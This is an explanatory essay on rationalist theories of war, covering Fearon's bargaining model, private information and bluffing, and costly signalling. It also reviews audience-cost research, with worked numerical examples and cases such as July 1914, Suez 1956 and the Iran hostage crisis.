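# Whether unclear resolve and intentions cause wars between states, and whether standing diplomatic channels prevent them

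## What it means to communicate resolve and intentions

When two governments are in dispute, each tries to judge how much the other will endure before it gives way, and what the other plans to do. Political scientists call these *resolve* and *intentions*. Many familiar accounts trace wars to a mistake about one of them. According to such accounts, North Korea's leaders misjudged in 1950 whether the United States would fight for South Korea, and a few months later American leaders misjudged whether China would fight for the North. Governments keep embassies, hotlines and notification agreements (promises to tell the other side about events such as missile launches) partly in the hope of avoiding such mistakes.

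Mistakes are worth looking for because war destroys lives and wealth on both sides, including the winner's. The two governments could in principle avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. He rejects the common view that a war needs no further explanation if the leaders on both sides wanted it, because even a leader who thinks a conquest is worth the losses would rather gain the territory without them.

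### The bargaining model

Fearon's model needs only a few quantities. States A and B are dividing a good worth 1, which could be a stretch of territory. Call A's share x, which leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything; otherwise B takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, whoever wins. On average, then:

- A can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA from a war, which comes to p − cA.
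- B can expect (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB, which comes to 1 − p − cB.

A does better with a deal than with a war if x is greater than p − cA. B does better with a deal if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Any share for A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better than war for both. This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, so such a deal exists as long as fighting costs both sides something.

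Suppose the two are evenly matched, so that p = 0.5, and the damage from a war would be 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. A expects 0.40 from fighting and will refuse any smaller share, while B expects 0.45 and will let A have up to 0.55. Both will therefore accept any split in the range that gives A between 0.40 and 0.55. An even split gives A 0.10 more than war would and B 0.05 more. If A were much stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would shift to 0.70 to 0.85. A would get more, but both sides could still do better by settling than by fighting.

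The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both governments know this even if they disagree about the figure. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling, so they like a certain half of the good at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Third, the good is divisible. A throne is hard to divide, and a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. But Fearon points out that states can usually make up the difference with money or with concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The two countries went to war anyway, which suggests that something other than indivisibility prevented a deal.

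Misjudgement is one of several explanations of war. Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the losses of war, but a ruler who collects the gains while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses may lose nothing overall. There may then be no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon considers wars that arise this way important but leaves them aside, along with wars that irrational leaders start.

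### Resolve, intentions and capabilities

*Capabilities* are what a state's forces can do, and they set p in the model. *Resolve* is how much cost and risk a state will bear rather than concede. Resolve affects cA and cB because Fearon measures the costs of war against the value of what is at stake. A state that cares a great deal about a province has a low c even if the war would kill many of its soldiers. *Intentions* are what a state plans to do, including whether it will attack if others leave it alone. They determine whether any state makes a demand.

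Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) sorts adversaries by their intentions towards the existing order. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power abroad. An opportunistic state would like more power but stops pursuing it when the likely losses look high. A status quo state wants only to keep the relative power it has. A neighbour's clear show of resolve is most likely to deter an opportunistic state. A status quo state needs reassurance about the neighbour's intentions, and a show of resolve can frighten it because troops sent to defend a border look much like troops sent to cross it. When one state's defensive measures make another less secure, political scientists call it a *security dilemma*.

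Resolve is hard to observe. This was the central point of a talk by Joshua Kertzer of Harvard, summarised in *Resolve in International Politics* (2019) by SMA, a US defence research programme. He described resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and said that the other side's breaking point is not easy to find. His book, also called *Resolve in International Politics*, compares resolve to willpower. It defines resolve as the firmness with which an actor sticks to a purpose, as distinct from the purpose itself and the means to achieve it. The book also warns that scholars often infer resolve from results, concluding for example that the United States must have been less resolved than North Vietnam because it lost. This reasoning can explain any outcome after the event. To blame a war on misjudged resolve, a historian needs evidence from before the war about what each government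 believed.

Intentions may be no easier to communicate than resolve. Rosato (2015) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. If he is right, confidence about a great power's intentions is usually misplaced, however often its diplomats explain them. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied to him in the same journal, in *Correspondence*.

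### Private information, and why states show some things and hide others

*Private information* is what a government knows about its own strength, resolve or plans that others do not. It can lead to war even when there are settlements both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose that, in the example of the evenly matched states, A knows p and its own cost but is unsure about B's. A thinks B is equally likely to be resolute, with a cost of 0.05, or irresolute, with a cost of 0.25. B will let A take up to 0.55 if it is resolute and up to 0.75 if it is irresolute. If A demands 0.55, it gets 0.55 for certain. If it demands 0.75, it gets that half the time and a war worth 0.40 to it the other half, which averages 0.575. A therefore does better on average by demanding 0.75, even though half the time this leads to a war that is worse for both states than a settlement they could have reached. These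 figures are only illustrative, but Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, a state that cannot learn its rival's costs, and whose own costs are not too large, will choose a demand that carries some risk of war.

If B truthfully told A how resolute it was, A would demand 0.55 of the good from a resolute B and 0.75 from an irresolute one, and neither type would fight. But an irresolute B that passes for resolute keeps 0.45 of the good instead of 0.25, so it has an incentive to bluff, and A has a reason to doubt whatever B says. Ignorance alone therefore explains little. According to Fearon, an explanation of a war has to identify what kept the governments from sharing what they knew.

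States often have military reasons not to reveal their capabilities. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes capabilities that may work only while the adversary does not understand them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets did build quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to recover part of its advantage. Such secrecy protects an advantage in battle, but a capability cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists.

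Secrecy can also hide the bargaining range. Suppose B has a secret weapon that cuts A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3. B will now concede a share of at most 0.35. A still believes its chance is 0.5 and refuses any share under 0.40, so no share satisfies both. If B explains the weapon, A may find a way to counter it.

A government in B's position has good reason to advertise its resolve and stay vague about its means. Sometimes it can compromise by revealing that a weapon works but hiding how. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false details about how. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a study of the same problem, adds that a long peacetime rivalry can make it worthwhile to reveal a secret capability, depending partly on how unique the capability is.

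### Four conditions for a message

A message can avert a conflict only if one government sends it, it arrives in time, and the other government believes it and decides differently as a result. Each of these steps has failed in practice.

Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and they knew far more than the Russians did about their own largely untested army. Communicating this to Russia might have helped Japan, but its leaders could not reveal what they knew, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength. Most historians of the war, Fearon reports, think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. The Tsar's government made no real concessions over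 Korea or Manchuria, and Japan went to war.

In July 1914 a British warning to Germany came late. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany had already taken steps that were hard to reverse. The warning was late partly because the German Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with Grey's proposals for a conference and avoided asking directly what Britain would do.

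Russia's warning in the same crisis came early, but German leaders discounted it. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings, writing to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Historians still argue about 1914, however, and a school associated with Fritz Fischer holds that Germany wanted the war. If so, even a warning that Berlin believed might have changed little.

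According to an article in War on the Rocks, Saddam Hussein fully expected the United States to take action against him and chose to resist anyway. Better wording or delivery of the American threat would not have helped.

Because a message has to meet all four conditions, the others limit how much improving one can help. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all four would hold about 41% of the time. A telephone line that guaranteed timely arrival would raise the figure to 51%.

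### Standing channels

A *standing channel* is a government-to-government link that two states arrange in advance and keep open in calm and in crisis. The main kinds are these:

- A resident embassy is a permanent mission in the other state's capital. The ambassador delivers messages in person, and the staff report home on what the host government says and seems to want.
- A leaders' hotline carries urgent messages between heads of government, by voice or in writing, without the delays of ordinary diplomatic traffic.
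- A military line connects defence ministries or commanders. They use it mainly to sort out encounters between ships, aircraft or troops.
- A notification centre is a staffed office that sends and receives the notices that two states have promised each other, for instance about missile launches or accidents.
- A regular dialogue brings officials together on a schedule, usually on one subject. It suits slow questions about plans better than emergencies.

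Standing diplomatic channels make it easier to send a message and to get it there in time. It is much less clear that they make the message more believable, since a government can send a bluff over a hotline as quickly as the truth. The embassies of 1914 did carry messages between governments. The German ambassador in St Petersburg heard Russia's warning at first hand, and from 26 July his colleague in London, Prince Lichnowsky, was reporting that Britain might join France and Russia.

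### Two separate questions

Whether unclear resolve and intentions cause wars is one question. Whether standing channels prevent wars is another, and the answers can come apart.

Misjudgement could have caused many wars that no diplomatic channel would have prevented, because one government had a reason to hide its resolve or intentions, or because its rival had a reason to doubt what it said. Other wars begin even though both sides read each other correctly, for instance because one side could not be trusted to keep a deal once it had grown stronger.

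Diplomatic channels might prevent wars without making anyone's intentions clearer. For example, two admirals on a military line can agree to move their ships apart. An ambassador can negotiate terms, and a president can use a private line to offer a concession that would be too politically damaging to make in public.

If states that exchange ambassadors fight each other less, that would be some evidence that embassies prevent wars, but it would not show that they do so by clarifying intentions. It might show only that states on good terms send ambassadors. Similarly, historians may prove from archives that a government misjudged its rival on the eve of a war, but still not know whether a hotline would have corrected the mistake.

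## Why states conceal or exaggerate their willingness to fight

Fearon's theory of war centers on why governments can't prevent wars of misjudgment simply by asking each other how willing they are to fight.

### Why ignorance is not enough

Writers who blame war on misjudgement usually mean one of two mistakes, one of which is about relative strength. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and Fearon shows how this can happen with an example. Two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each values a war at $80 and refuses any smaller share, but no split of $100 gives both of them $80.

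Rational governments should find it hard to keep disagreeing about who would win a war. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with the same information will assign an uncertain event the same probability. Two rational governments that disagree about who would win must therefore know different things. Each then has reason to doubt its own estimate, and if they pooled their knowledge, they would agree on the odds and could identify a deal. Scholars of litigation likewise first explained costly trials by the parties' conflicting expectations of the verdict, and later traced those expectations to what each party privately knew about its case.

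The other mistake concerns willingness to fight. Two states may agree completely about who would win, but one demands too much because it does not know how much the other cares about the issue. Fearon uses this possibility to correct Blainey, because it means states can fight without disagreeing about their strength. But this does not explain why the first state did not find out how much the other cared before making its demand.

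James Fearon argues that governments have an incentive to misrepresent what they know because they want good terms as well as peace. A state may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may also hide its willingness, for instance to keep the advantage of striking first. In July 1914 the German chancellor concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, partly because he feared that Germany would look like the aggressor to its own Social Democrats and the British public.

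Some of this behaviour is aimed at states outside the dispute. If a government compromises, they may conclude that it is unwilling to accept the losses of war and make demands of their own. Fearon notes that some writers explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation such as Finland or Chechnya may also fight a war it expects to lose, to show that it is hard to subjugate.

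Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan dared not show Russia how strong its forces were, but an ally could find out. Most European observers shared Russia's belief that Japan would lose. Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally, had a better idea of how capable and well organised the Japanese forces were.

### The larger demand and the risk of war

States A and B are again evenly matched (p = 0.5), and war still costs A 0.10. This time war costs B 0.05 if it is tough and 0.40 if it is soft, and only B knows which it is. A tough B will let A have up to 0.55 of the good, and a soft B up to 0.90.

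A has two sensible choices, which are to demand 0.55 or 0.90. A demand between them would drive a tough B to war and take less from a soft B than it would concede. A demand above 0.90 would drive either type to war.

| A's demand | A's payoff if B is tough | A's payoff if B is soft | A's average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 (war) | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Let s be the chance that B is soft. The larger demand is worth 0.90s + 0.40(1 − s) to A, which is more than 0.55 whenever s is greater than 0.3. At even odds, A makes the larger demand and war follows half the time. A knows the risk and accepts it because the extra 0.35 it gets from a soft B outweighs the 0.15 it loses by fighting a tough one.

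Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same trade-off. A state that makes threats wants the largest concessions it can get and wants to avoid the costs of war, but larger demands carry a greater risk of war. How much risk it accepts depends partly on how much war would cost it. If war cost A 0.40 instead of 0.10, A would make the larger demand only if the chance that B was soft exceeded about 0.56. At even odds, A would make the smaller demand, 0.55, and there would be no war.

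Letting B speak first would not help. A soft B would keep 0.10 if it admitted it was soft and 0.45 if A believed it was tough, so both types would say "tough". A would learn nothing and still demand 0.90.

If A tries to reward honesty, a soft B will admit that it is soft only if it gets at least the 0.45 it could have had by passing for tough. That leaves A with at most 0.55, which it could have had by making the smaller demand.

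B's silence leaves A worse off. If A knew B's type, it would take 0.55 from a tough B and 0.90 from a soft one, for an average of 0.725 instead of 0.65. B would gain nothing, because a tough B gets 0.45 and a soft B gets 0.10 whether or not A knows which it faces.

Fearon proved a more general version of this result. If B loses nothing by making a statement, and A does not choose at random among demands, A will make the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war will be the same as if B had said nothing. Fearon suspected that the result also held when A chose at random, but he could not prove it.

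The proof covers statements that a state can make without harming itself, in a single dispute over how much each side gets. It does not cover statements that harm the state making them, or states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation. The effect of talk also depends on what a state is uncertain about. Bils and Spaniel (2017) found in *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* that talk can bring peace when one state is unsure which policy the other prefers.

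### Whether a better procedure would help

In the example, A makes one demand and B accepts it or fights. Real governments also make counteroffers, pause talks and call in mediators, and one might hope that these extra steps would reveal how willing each side is to fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found a way to study every such bargaining procedure at once. They start from an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither state could do better by changing its own. Suppose both states hand their strategies to a neutral clerk. Each privately tells the clerk whether it is tough or soft, and the clerk works out and announces how the bargaining would have ended. Lying to the clerk would amount to using the other type's strategy in the original bargaining, which by assumption would not leave the state better off. Both states therefore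 tell the truth, and the outcome is the same as before. Economists call this the *revelation principle*. If no truthful arrangement with a clerk can guarantee peace, no negotiation can either.

Fey and Ramsay assume that agreements are voluntary, so either state can use force if a proposed deal is worse for it than war. They then look at uncertainty about strength separately from uncertainty about the costs of war, which includes uncertainty about resolve.

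When states know the odds of victory but not each other's costs of fighting, some procedure can always keep the peace. An arbitrator could propose a split that matches the odds, and neither state would have to reveal anything. In the example, each state would get half, which is better than war for A (0.50 against 0.40), for a tough B (0.50 against 0.45) and for a soft B (0.50 against 0.10).

A more resolved state can expect better terms than a less resolved one only if there is some risk of war. Without that risk, the less resolved state would have nothing to lose by acting tough to get the same terms. Fey and Ramsay prove that any arrangement that always keeps the peace must give a state the same expected terms whatever its costs of war. If those costs can be as low as zero, each state's expected share must equal its chance of winning.

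A state in the stronger bargaining position may not want an arbitrator. In the example, A would get 0.50 from arbitration and expects 0.65 from its own risky demand. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, show that this preference is general when only one side has private information. A state that could choose the procedure would issue an ultimatum or pick a procedure that leads to the same result. They also show that, for a wide class of procedures, even a long exchange of offers ends with the same risk of war and the same division as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. The example's assumption of a single offer is therefore less restrictive than it seems.

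Earlier writers had expected ultimatums to make war more likely, but Fey and Kenkel found no statistically significant link in data from real crises. That result fits Fey and Kenkel's theory, although noisy data could also have hidden a real effect.

Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, object that many models make war too hard to avoid. States often settle after several rounds of offers, and it is unclear why a government would start a costly war when it could keep negotiating. In their own model, peaceful outcomes exist as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. Fey and Ramsay accept this and point out that the tough and soft types do equally well in those outcomes, as their theorem requires. Private information about resolve therefore makes war possible but not inevitable.

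### When the uncertainty is about strength

Before the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked. But they did not know, according to Fey and Ramsay, how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. This kind of uncertainty is harder to settle peacefully than uncertainty about whether a state is willing to fight.

Suppose two states each have an army that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the owner knows which. Equal armies each win half the time, and a strong army beats a weak one 80% of the time. A state with a strong army then expects to win 65% of the time, the average of 50% and 80%. If each state's losses from war equal 10% of the value of what is in dispute, a strong state will refuse any deal that gives it less than 55% of that value.

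An arrangement that always kept the peace would have to give weak states the same expected share as strong ones, since otherwise weak states would claim to be strong. Each state would then need 0.55, for a total of 1.10, but the good is worth only 1, so no negotiation, mediator or arbitrator can guarantee peace in this case.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem gives the general condition for avoiding war, based on how likely the strongest possible version of each state thinks it is to win. If the sum of these two probabilities exceeds 1 by more than the combined cost of war, every procedure carries some risk of war. Otherwise, there is a procedure that can always keep the peace. In the example, the sum is 1.30, so the combined cost would have to be at least 0.30 for such a procedure to exist.

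When only the costs of war are uncertain, both states agree on the odds of victory, so some division of the disputed good is acceptable to both. If A's chance of winning is p, then even if war cost them nothing, A would insist on a share of no more than p and B on no more than 1 − p, and those shares add up to 1. When strength is uncertain, two strong states can each have good reason to expect victory, and the shares they demand can add up to more than 1.

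An outside power could make up the difference with a subsidy. In the example, 0.10 would be enough to give each state 0.55. But when war would do little damage, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

Even when a peaceful procedure exists, the states may not be using it. Fey and Ramsay show this with Reed's 2003 model, in which one state knows the odds and the other makes a single demand. Suppose the state making the demand thinks its chance of winning could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, with every value equally likely. Some procedure can guarantee peace once the combined cost of war reaches 0.2, but a single demand guarantees it only once the cost reaches 0.4.

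Scholars disagree about whether rational states can fight because both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay proved that they cannot in a class of models where war requires the consent of both sides. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2009) later defended the view that they can. Much of the dispute is about the consent requirement. Japan did not need American consent to attack Pearl Harbor, so the later paper's assumption that either side can start a war alone seems closer to how many wars begin.

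### Options short of war

Fey and Ramsay also prove that, when the only uncertainty is about the costs of war, lowering a state's costs never reduces its risk of war. The proof assumes that a crisis ends in either a settlement or a war. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add measures such as sanctions, cyberattacks and limited air strikes, and find that lower costs can then reduce the risk of war.

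In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a challenger harms a defender, who gets nothing by accepting it. A weaker defender gets 0.10 from war and 0.05 from a limited response, so it goes to war. A stronger defender gets 0.20 from war but 0.30 from a limited response, so it chooses the limited response. Kenkel and Schram compare this with Israel's response to a nuclear reactor it discovered in Syria in 2006. Israel regarded a nuclear-armed Syria as a threat to its existence and had a secret electronic means of disabling Syrian air defences. It used this in a single strike on the reactor and did not go to war.

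If the things that make a state readier for war also make it worse at limited measures, it may fight more often and end up worse off. Whether this happens in a given dispute is an empirical question. A rival cannot safely treat a limited response as a sign of weak resolve, because the state better able to fight may be the one that chose it.

### Objections and replies

Leaders are not always rational. Blainey attributed overconfidence before wars to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and telling leaders in such moods the truth may not help. Fearon agrees that irrationality matters, but argues that nobody can say how much without first working out what rational leaders would do.

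Fearon also reports some evidence against the part of his theory that concerns strength. If governments disagreed about strength because of private information, a rival's refusal to back down should make them less confident of victory, and diplomatic records should show leaders reasoning this way. Fearon knew of no clear example, although he found it very common for leaders to revise their view of a rival's resolve. Private information therefore seems to explain misjudged resolve better than misjudged strength, which may owe more to overconfidence or the difficulty of predicting how a war will go.

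States are also not single decision-makers. Counting a leader's political interests among the costs and benefits of war can answer part of this objection. Kenkel and Schram consider a leader who privately worries about losing popular support and hopes that a war will rally the public. Such a leader's private information includes a low cost of war that foreigners cannot see. The theory applies less well to a divided cabinet that has not yet decided whether it would fight. Fearon's model assumes that B knows its own resolve, but this cabinet does not, so it cannot reveal its resolve even if it wants to be honest.

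Another objection is that governments always have secrets and reasons to bluff, so these cannot explain why only some disputes end in war. Fearon concedes the point as stated. The explanation has to come from conditions that vary between disputes, such as how much war would harm A or how likely B is to be soft in the example above.

Another difficulty with explaining wars by uncertainty is that some last for years. Fighting shows each side how strong and determined the other is, so a war caused by uncertainty should end once they have learned this. In the example, a B that fights instead of conceding 0.90 has shown that it is tough, and both states would do better to settle at once.

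Part of the answer is that A can learn from B's refusal only because refusing leads to war. If A always gave way when B refused, a soft B would refuse too. Some fighting may therefore be necessary before A can tell whether B is soft. Fey and Ramsay also report that their main results hold if fighting can be indecisive and the states can keep bargaining while they fight.

Their reply defends private information as a cause of war, but it does not show that uncertainty lasts as long as the longest wars. Some of those wars may continue because neither side trusts the other to keep a deal. In others, a state may be fighting to impress governments outside the war, as Fearon suggests of small nations that resist much larger ones. Its enemy may have learned all it needs to know long before those governments have.

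## How threats and assurances become believable

An irresolute state gains by appearing resolute, so a resolute state that wants to convince its rival has to do something an irresolute one would not do. Political scientists call such an act a *costly signal*. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send one. A government can *sink costs* by accepting a loss at once, whatever happens next, as it does when it mobilises troops. Or it can *tie its hands* by ensuring that it will suffer a loss later only if it backs down, as a leader does by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking.

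### Sinking costs

Suppose a defender holds an island that cannot be split, and a challenger demands it. A resolute defender values the island at 1.0 and an irresolute one values it at 0.3, and only the defender knows which type it is. In a war, each side would have an even chance of winning the island and would lose 0.2 from the fighting either way.

- A resolute defender expects 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting. Conceding would leave it with 0, so it will fight.
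- An irresolute defender expects 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.05 from fighting, so it will concede.

Suppose the challenger also values the island at 0.3. It would lose 0.05 on average from a war but gain 0.3 if the defender gave way. Even if the challenger thinks the defender is 80% likely to be resolute, the demand is worth making, because its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. A resolute defender would like to warn the challenger off, but an irresolute defender would give the same warning.

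Now suppose the defender can mobilise its army, which lowers its payoff by 0.4. If the challenger withdraws in response, a resolute defender gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, twice what it expects from fighting. An irresolute defender would get 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is less than the 0 it gets by conceding. Only a resolute defender will mobilise, so the challenger learns which kind it faces. It withdraws if the defender mobilises and takes the island if not, and there is no war in either case.

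This works only if the mobilisation costs the right amount. At a cost of 0.2, an irresolute defender would still come out 0.1 ahead, so both kinds of defender would mobilise and the challenger would learn nothing. At a cost above 0.7, even a resolute defender would rather fight. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, similarly argues that building arms generally reveals nothing unless the spending is large compared with what the disputed issue might be worth.

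In this example, mobilisation reveals resolve but does not create it. If the challenger pressed on, an irresolute defender that had mobilised would still do better to concede (−0.40) than to fight (−0.45), because mobilising lowers both payoffs by the same 0.4.

Real mobilisations are more complicated because they also improve the odds of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both effects. If mobilising raised the defender's chance of victory from 50% to 80%, an irresolute defender would then expect 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 from fighting and would no longer concede. Mobilisation therefore ties hands as well as sinking costs. Models in which a signal has only one of these effects rule out bluffing, but Slantchev's model allows it, so a challenger that sees troops assemble may be facing a state that did not want to fight when it called them up.

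Some wars would be so destructive that neither side would choose to fight, however much it valued what was at stake. Trager (2016) recounts in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that Thomas Schelling compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together. One climber cannot credibly threaten to throw the other off the cliff, but can move closer to the edge, where both might slip.

Suppose war over the island cost 2 instead of 0.2. Fighting would then be worth −1.5 to a resolute defender and −1.85 to an irresolute one, so both would concede rather than start a war. Now suppose that standing firm wins the island 80% of the time and leads to an accidental war the other 20%. On average, standing firm is worth 0.5 to a resolute defender (0.8 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.5) and −0.13 to an irresolute one (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.85). Only the resolute defender stands firm, so its willingness to run the risk shows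 how much it cares, but one in five such crises ends in accidental war.

### Tying hands

A leader who publicly pledges to defend an island suffers politically only if voters later see the pledge broken. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*.

Suppose breaking the pledge would lower the payoff to an irresolute defender's leader by 0.1. Before the pledge, conceding was worth 0 and fighting −0.05, so the leader would have conceded. After the pledge, conceding is worth −0.1, so the leader will fight. Both kinds of defender will now fight, so the challenger no longer needs to know which kind it faces. It withdraws, and the irresolute defender keeps the island without fighting or breaking its pledge.

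The audience cost of breaking the pledge has to be larger than what the leader expects to lose by fighting. If it were only 0.03, an irresolute defender would still back down when challenged, and the pledge would not deter a challenger that knew this.

Defenders have good reason to prefer pledges to mobilisation, because a resolute defender whose pledge succeeds keeps the full 1.0 instead of 0.6. But two pledges can commit both sides to war. Suppose that on the same evening the challenger's leader promises to take the island, and would also lose 0.1 by breaking the promise. Each leader now prefers fighting (−0.05) to backing down (−0.1). They go to war even though, the day before, an irresolute defender would have given up the island and the challenger would have done without it.

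*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) explains that Fearon's theory allows for two outcomes. If one leader publicly commits to a position first, the other knows to keep quiet, and the committed side gets its way. But war can follow if both sides commit before they learn which is more resolute.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates the size of audience costs for individual countries. In its model, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because it can count on standing firm and on its opponent backing down. But higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful, because they would also discourage states from starting disputes with such countries. These conclusions come from a model fitted to data, so they depend on whether leaders really face the costs it assumes.

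### Survey evidence on audience costs

Audience costs are hard to observe because, as Kenneth Schultz pointed out, sensible leaders avoid making threats they may have to abandon. The larger these costs are, the less often anyone will see a leader incur them.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured audience costs with experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis. In some versions the president stayed out of it, and in others he threatened to use force and then backed down. The audience cost is the difference in approval between the two. Tomz found this cost across a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president used some force before backing down than when he only threatened to. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

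An audience cost binds a leader only if backing down is worse for him than war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) therefore used two large randomised experiments to measure presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that the cost of backing down was large even compared with the electoral cost of a small, unsuccessful war. The cost was larger when the threat had been specific, and respondents' party made little difference.

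A president who threatens force and then backs down may lose public support because he was inconsistent, but also because some people dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the second penalty a *belligerence cost*. They separated it from the penalty for inconsistency and concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency.

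A leader incurs the belligerence cost whether or not he then fights. If 0.06 of the 0.1 in the island example were a penalty for having made the threat at all, only the other 0.04 would depend on backing down. That is less than the 0.05 that an irresolute defender expects to lose in a war, so its leader would concede despite his pledge.

A president who backs down may also look incompetent, and *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) attributes most of the measured effect to this. Respondents guess for themselves whether an intervention would have worked, and according to the paper, the usual survey scenarios don't separate judgements about competence from concern for the nation's reputation.

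The researchers tried to separate the two by telling respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), on the blog Duck of Minerva, reports that respondents who believed an intervention would probably work thought less of a president who stayed out, so backing down from a threat looked less bad by comparison.

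Surveys also present the broken promise to people directly, and Snyder and Borghard doubt that real news coverage makes it so prominent. A real president can also explain why he backed down. In survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could cite new information that made backing down prudent. The Reagan administration had such an explanation when it dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

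### Audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They concentrated on the cases that should have suited the theory best, such as those with a clear ultimatum, and found hardly any evidence that audience costs had mattered. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

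The clearest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis of 1956, after President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. On 30 October Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull their forces back ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then accepted a ceasefire on 6 November after the United States threatened to cut off financial help to Britain.

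Neither government suffered much for this at home. In September, 49% of British respondents opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% favoured it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of poor health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% in July 1956 to 39% the following March.

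Suez is an imperfect test, since Britain and France used some force and American pressure gave Eden an excuse to stop. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had carried out the ultimatum. They add that, by Tomz's reasoning, a token use of force should have increased the punishment.

Eden's dependence on public opinion seems to have weakened his threat. One of Nasser's advisers recalled that Nasser saw films of a mass antiwar rally in London and cancelled a plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. This fits Schultz's view that foreign governments judge a democracy's threats partly by whether the opposition party supports them. Britain's Labour opposition had attacked the ultimatum as soon as Eden issued it.

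The Iran hostage crisis hurt President Carter politically, apparently because much of the public wanted stronger action rather than because he broke a threat. In November 1979, soon after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, 70% of Americans opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January, 58% thought Carter should have taken stronger action. In March, 45% wanted to do whatever was necessary, even if it meant military action, and 44% did not. Carter did not threaten military action to free the hostages until April. By then, much of the public was already more hawkish than he was, so its anger at his weakness does not show that it minded a broken threat.

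Leaders also tend to avoid the clear commitments that would expose them to audience costs. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied threats in twentieth-century crises and found none that created a new commitment for the threatening state. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them room to retreat. Fearon's theory does not easily explain this, because a leader who intends to fight will never incur the audience cost and so should be willing to make the threat as explicit as possible. Fearon acknowledged that leaders often hedge, and suggested that they may fear upsetting voters who oppose war or encouraging an ally to provoke one.

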